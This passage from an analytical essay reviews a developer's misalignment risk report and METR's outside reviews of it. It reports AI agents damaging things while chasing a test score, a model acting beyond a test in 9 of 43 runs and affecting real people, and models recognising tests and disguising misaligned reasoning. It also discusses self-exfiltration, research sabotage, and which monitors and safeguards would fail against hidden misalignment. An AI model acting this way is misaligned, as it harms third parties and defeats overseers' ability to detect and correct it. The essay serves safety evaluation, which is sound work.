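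He also argues that the list leans towards deliberate harm, whereas most of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was a side effect of the agents pursuing a test score. That incident, the most serious public one of the summer, doesn't fit neatly into any of the eight pathways. Anthropic could fairly reply that it was not a catastrophe, and that the list only has to cover catastrophes. Still, the poor fit is a reason to trust the list less about events that nobody has seen.

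Developers could test whether a list of pathways is complete by using a method that biologists use to count fish. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and let them go, and then see how many of the next catch have marks. Similarly, two teams could list pathways separately and see how many are on both lists. If each team found eight and six were on both lists, the estimated total would be 8 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 10.7. The teams would have found ten different pathways, so they would probably have missed about one. If only four were on both lists, they would have found 12 of an estimated 16, so they would probably have missed about four.

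The estimate would probably be too low, because the teams would have read the same papers and would tend to think of the same pathways. But a rough number would still be more informative than a claim that the list is sufficient. Outside reviewers can also add missing pathways themselves. Google DeepMind has published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and its outside reviewers disputed some of the assumptions and added pathways.

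The rest of the total is deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates as a low risk. It thinks that planting a capable backdoor undetected would be difficult, and that the people able to do it are unlikely to want a catastrophe. The second reason is weaker than it looks because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone could tamper with a model for a limited purpose and cause much more harm than they intended.

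### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The increase doesn't seem to come from any single rating in the equation. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

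That was a sensible decision, and it shows that the equation leaves out the chance that the argument behind the estimate is wrong. A risk estimate should include that chance. Suppose the argument implies a 0.1% risk, but there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.6%. More than four-fifths of that comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the 0.1% figure would hardly improve the estimate.

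A total risk rating of "very low" would also have been hard to defend for a simpler reason. Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment, which is only part of the total, as "low", so Mowshowitz concludes that the total had to be at least "low". He would be inclined to call it "medium", but he doesn't think anyone has strictly defined the difference between these ratings. Without definitions, outsiders can tell that Anthropic became more worried, but not by how much.

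The incidents also bear on the rating for known misalignment. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them partly to a failure of operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems with the models before, so they are known kinds of misalignment. According to the risk report, such kinds are expected to cause little catastrophic harm.

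When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's test of Mythos 5. Its review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed in October. In 9 of AISI's 43 runs, the model had taken actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. None of these actions was catastrophic, so the report's rating of the expected harm from known misalignment may well still be right, but Anthropic made that rating before studying one of the clearest examples.

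Estimates like these also depend on the safeguards being switched on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed elsewhere in the same report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, the non-profit that assessed rogue deployments at four companies, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. It has repeatedly agreed with their conclusions while doubting parts of their arguments.

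Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic had designed its argument to apply to later models with similar abilities and risks. But in the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet the conditions for this, so the argument already excluded some of Anthropic's models when the company published it.

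In its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed with the overall conclusion but found several subclaims weak. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment's sensitivity. METR thought the results might be less reliable because models can recognise tests. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. METR recommended investigating the models' awareness of tests and the possibility that they disguise misaligned reasoning. These doubts concern the premise that Anthropic later used as its first claim.

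METR's confidence also rested partly on the model's uneventful weeks of public use, which are useful evidence because they don't come from a test that the model might recognise. No such evidence exists for Model 2, because Anthropic kept it inside the company. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily, and the company began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. But Mowshowitz notes that the review before internal use was much shorter than a full one and relied mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. The models that a developer uses only internally may be its most capable, and outsiders have the least experience of them.

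Jurkovic and colleagues wrote METR's October review of the August report's misalignment section. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR changed some wording in response to the company's comments but none of its conclusions. In a section heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summed up the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

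METR had much better access for a companion review of a different threat, AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This pattern of agreement is moderately reassuring, because METR has shown that it will criticise the reasoning. But METR and Anthropic rely on much of the same evidence, so their conclusions aren't independent, and a model that misled one would probably mislead the other.

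The August report also contains a review by Claude, which raised at least one substantive concern, that training may have influenced how well the models do in the alignment assessment. An AI reviewer can find real faults in an argument, and readers can check each one for themselves. Readers can't check its approval that way, and they should give it very little weight when the question is whether models like the reviewer are hiding something.

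### If the models could hide their aims

Anthropic claims that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if unknown pervasive misalignment exists. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that if nobody has detected the misalignment, nobody is likely to have mitigated it.

He is right about safeguards that begin with an alarm. Others, such as a strict outbound limit or a rule that several people must approve each copy of the weights, work without one. How much protection remains therefore depends on how many safeguards work without anyone noticing that something is wrong.

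Anthropic could answer this directly by rating each safeguard twice, once as things stand and once assuming the company's first claim is false. RAND's test for independent layers is similar. On the second rating, a good outbound limit would keep most of its value against self-exfiltration, while a monitor that looks for suspicious reasoning would lose most of its value against any threat. Almost the only safeguard left against diffuse research sabotage would be people checking the work itself.
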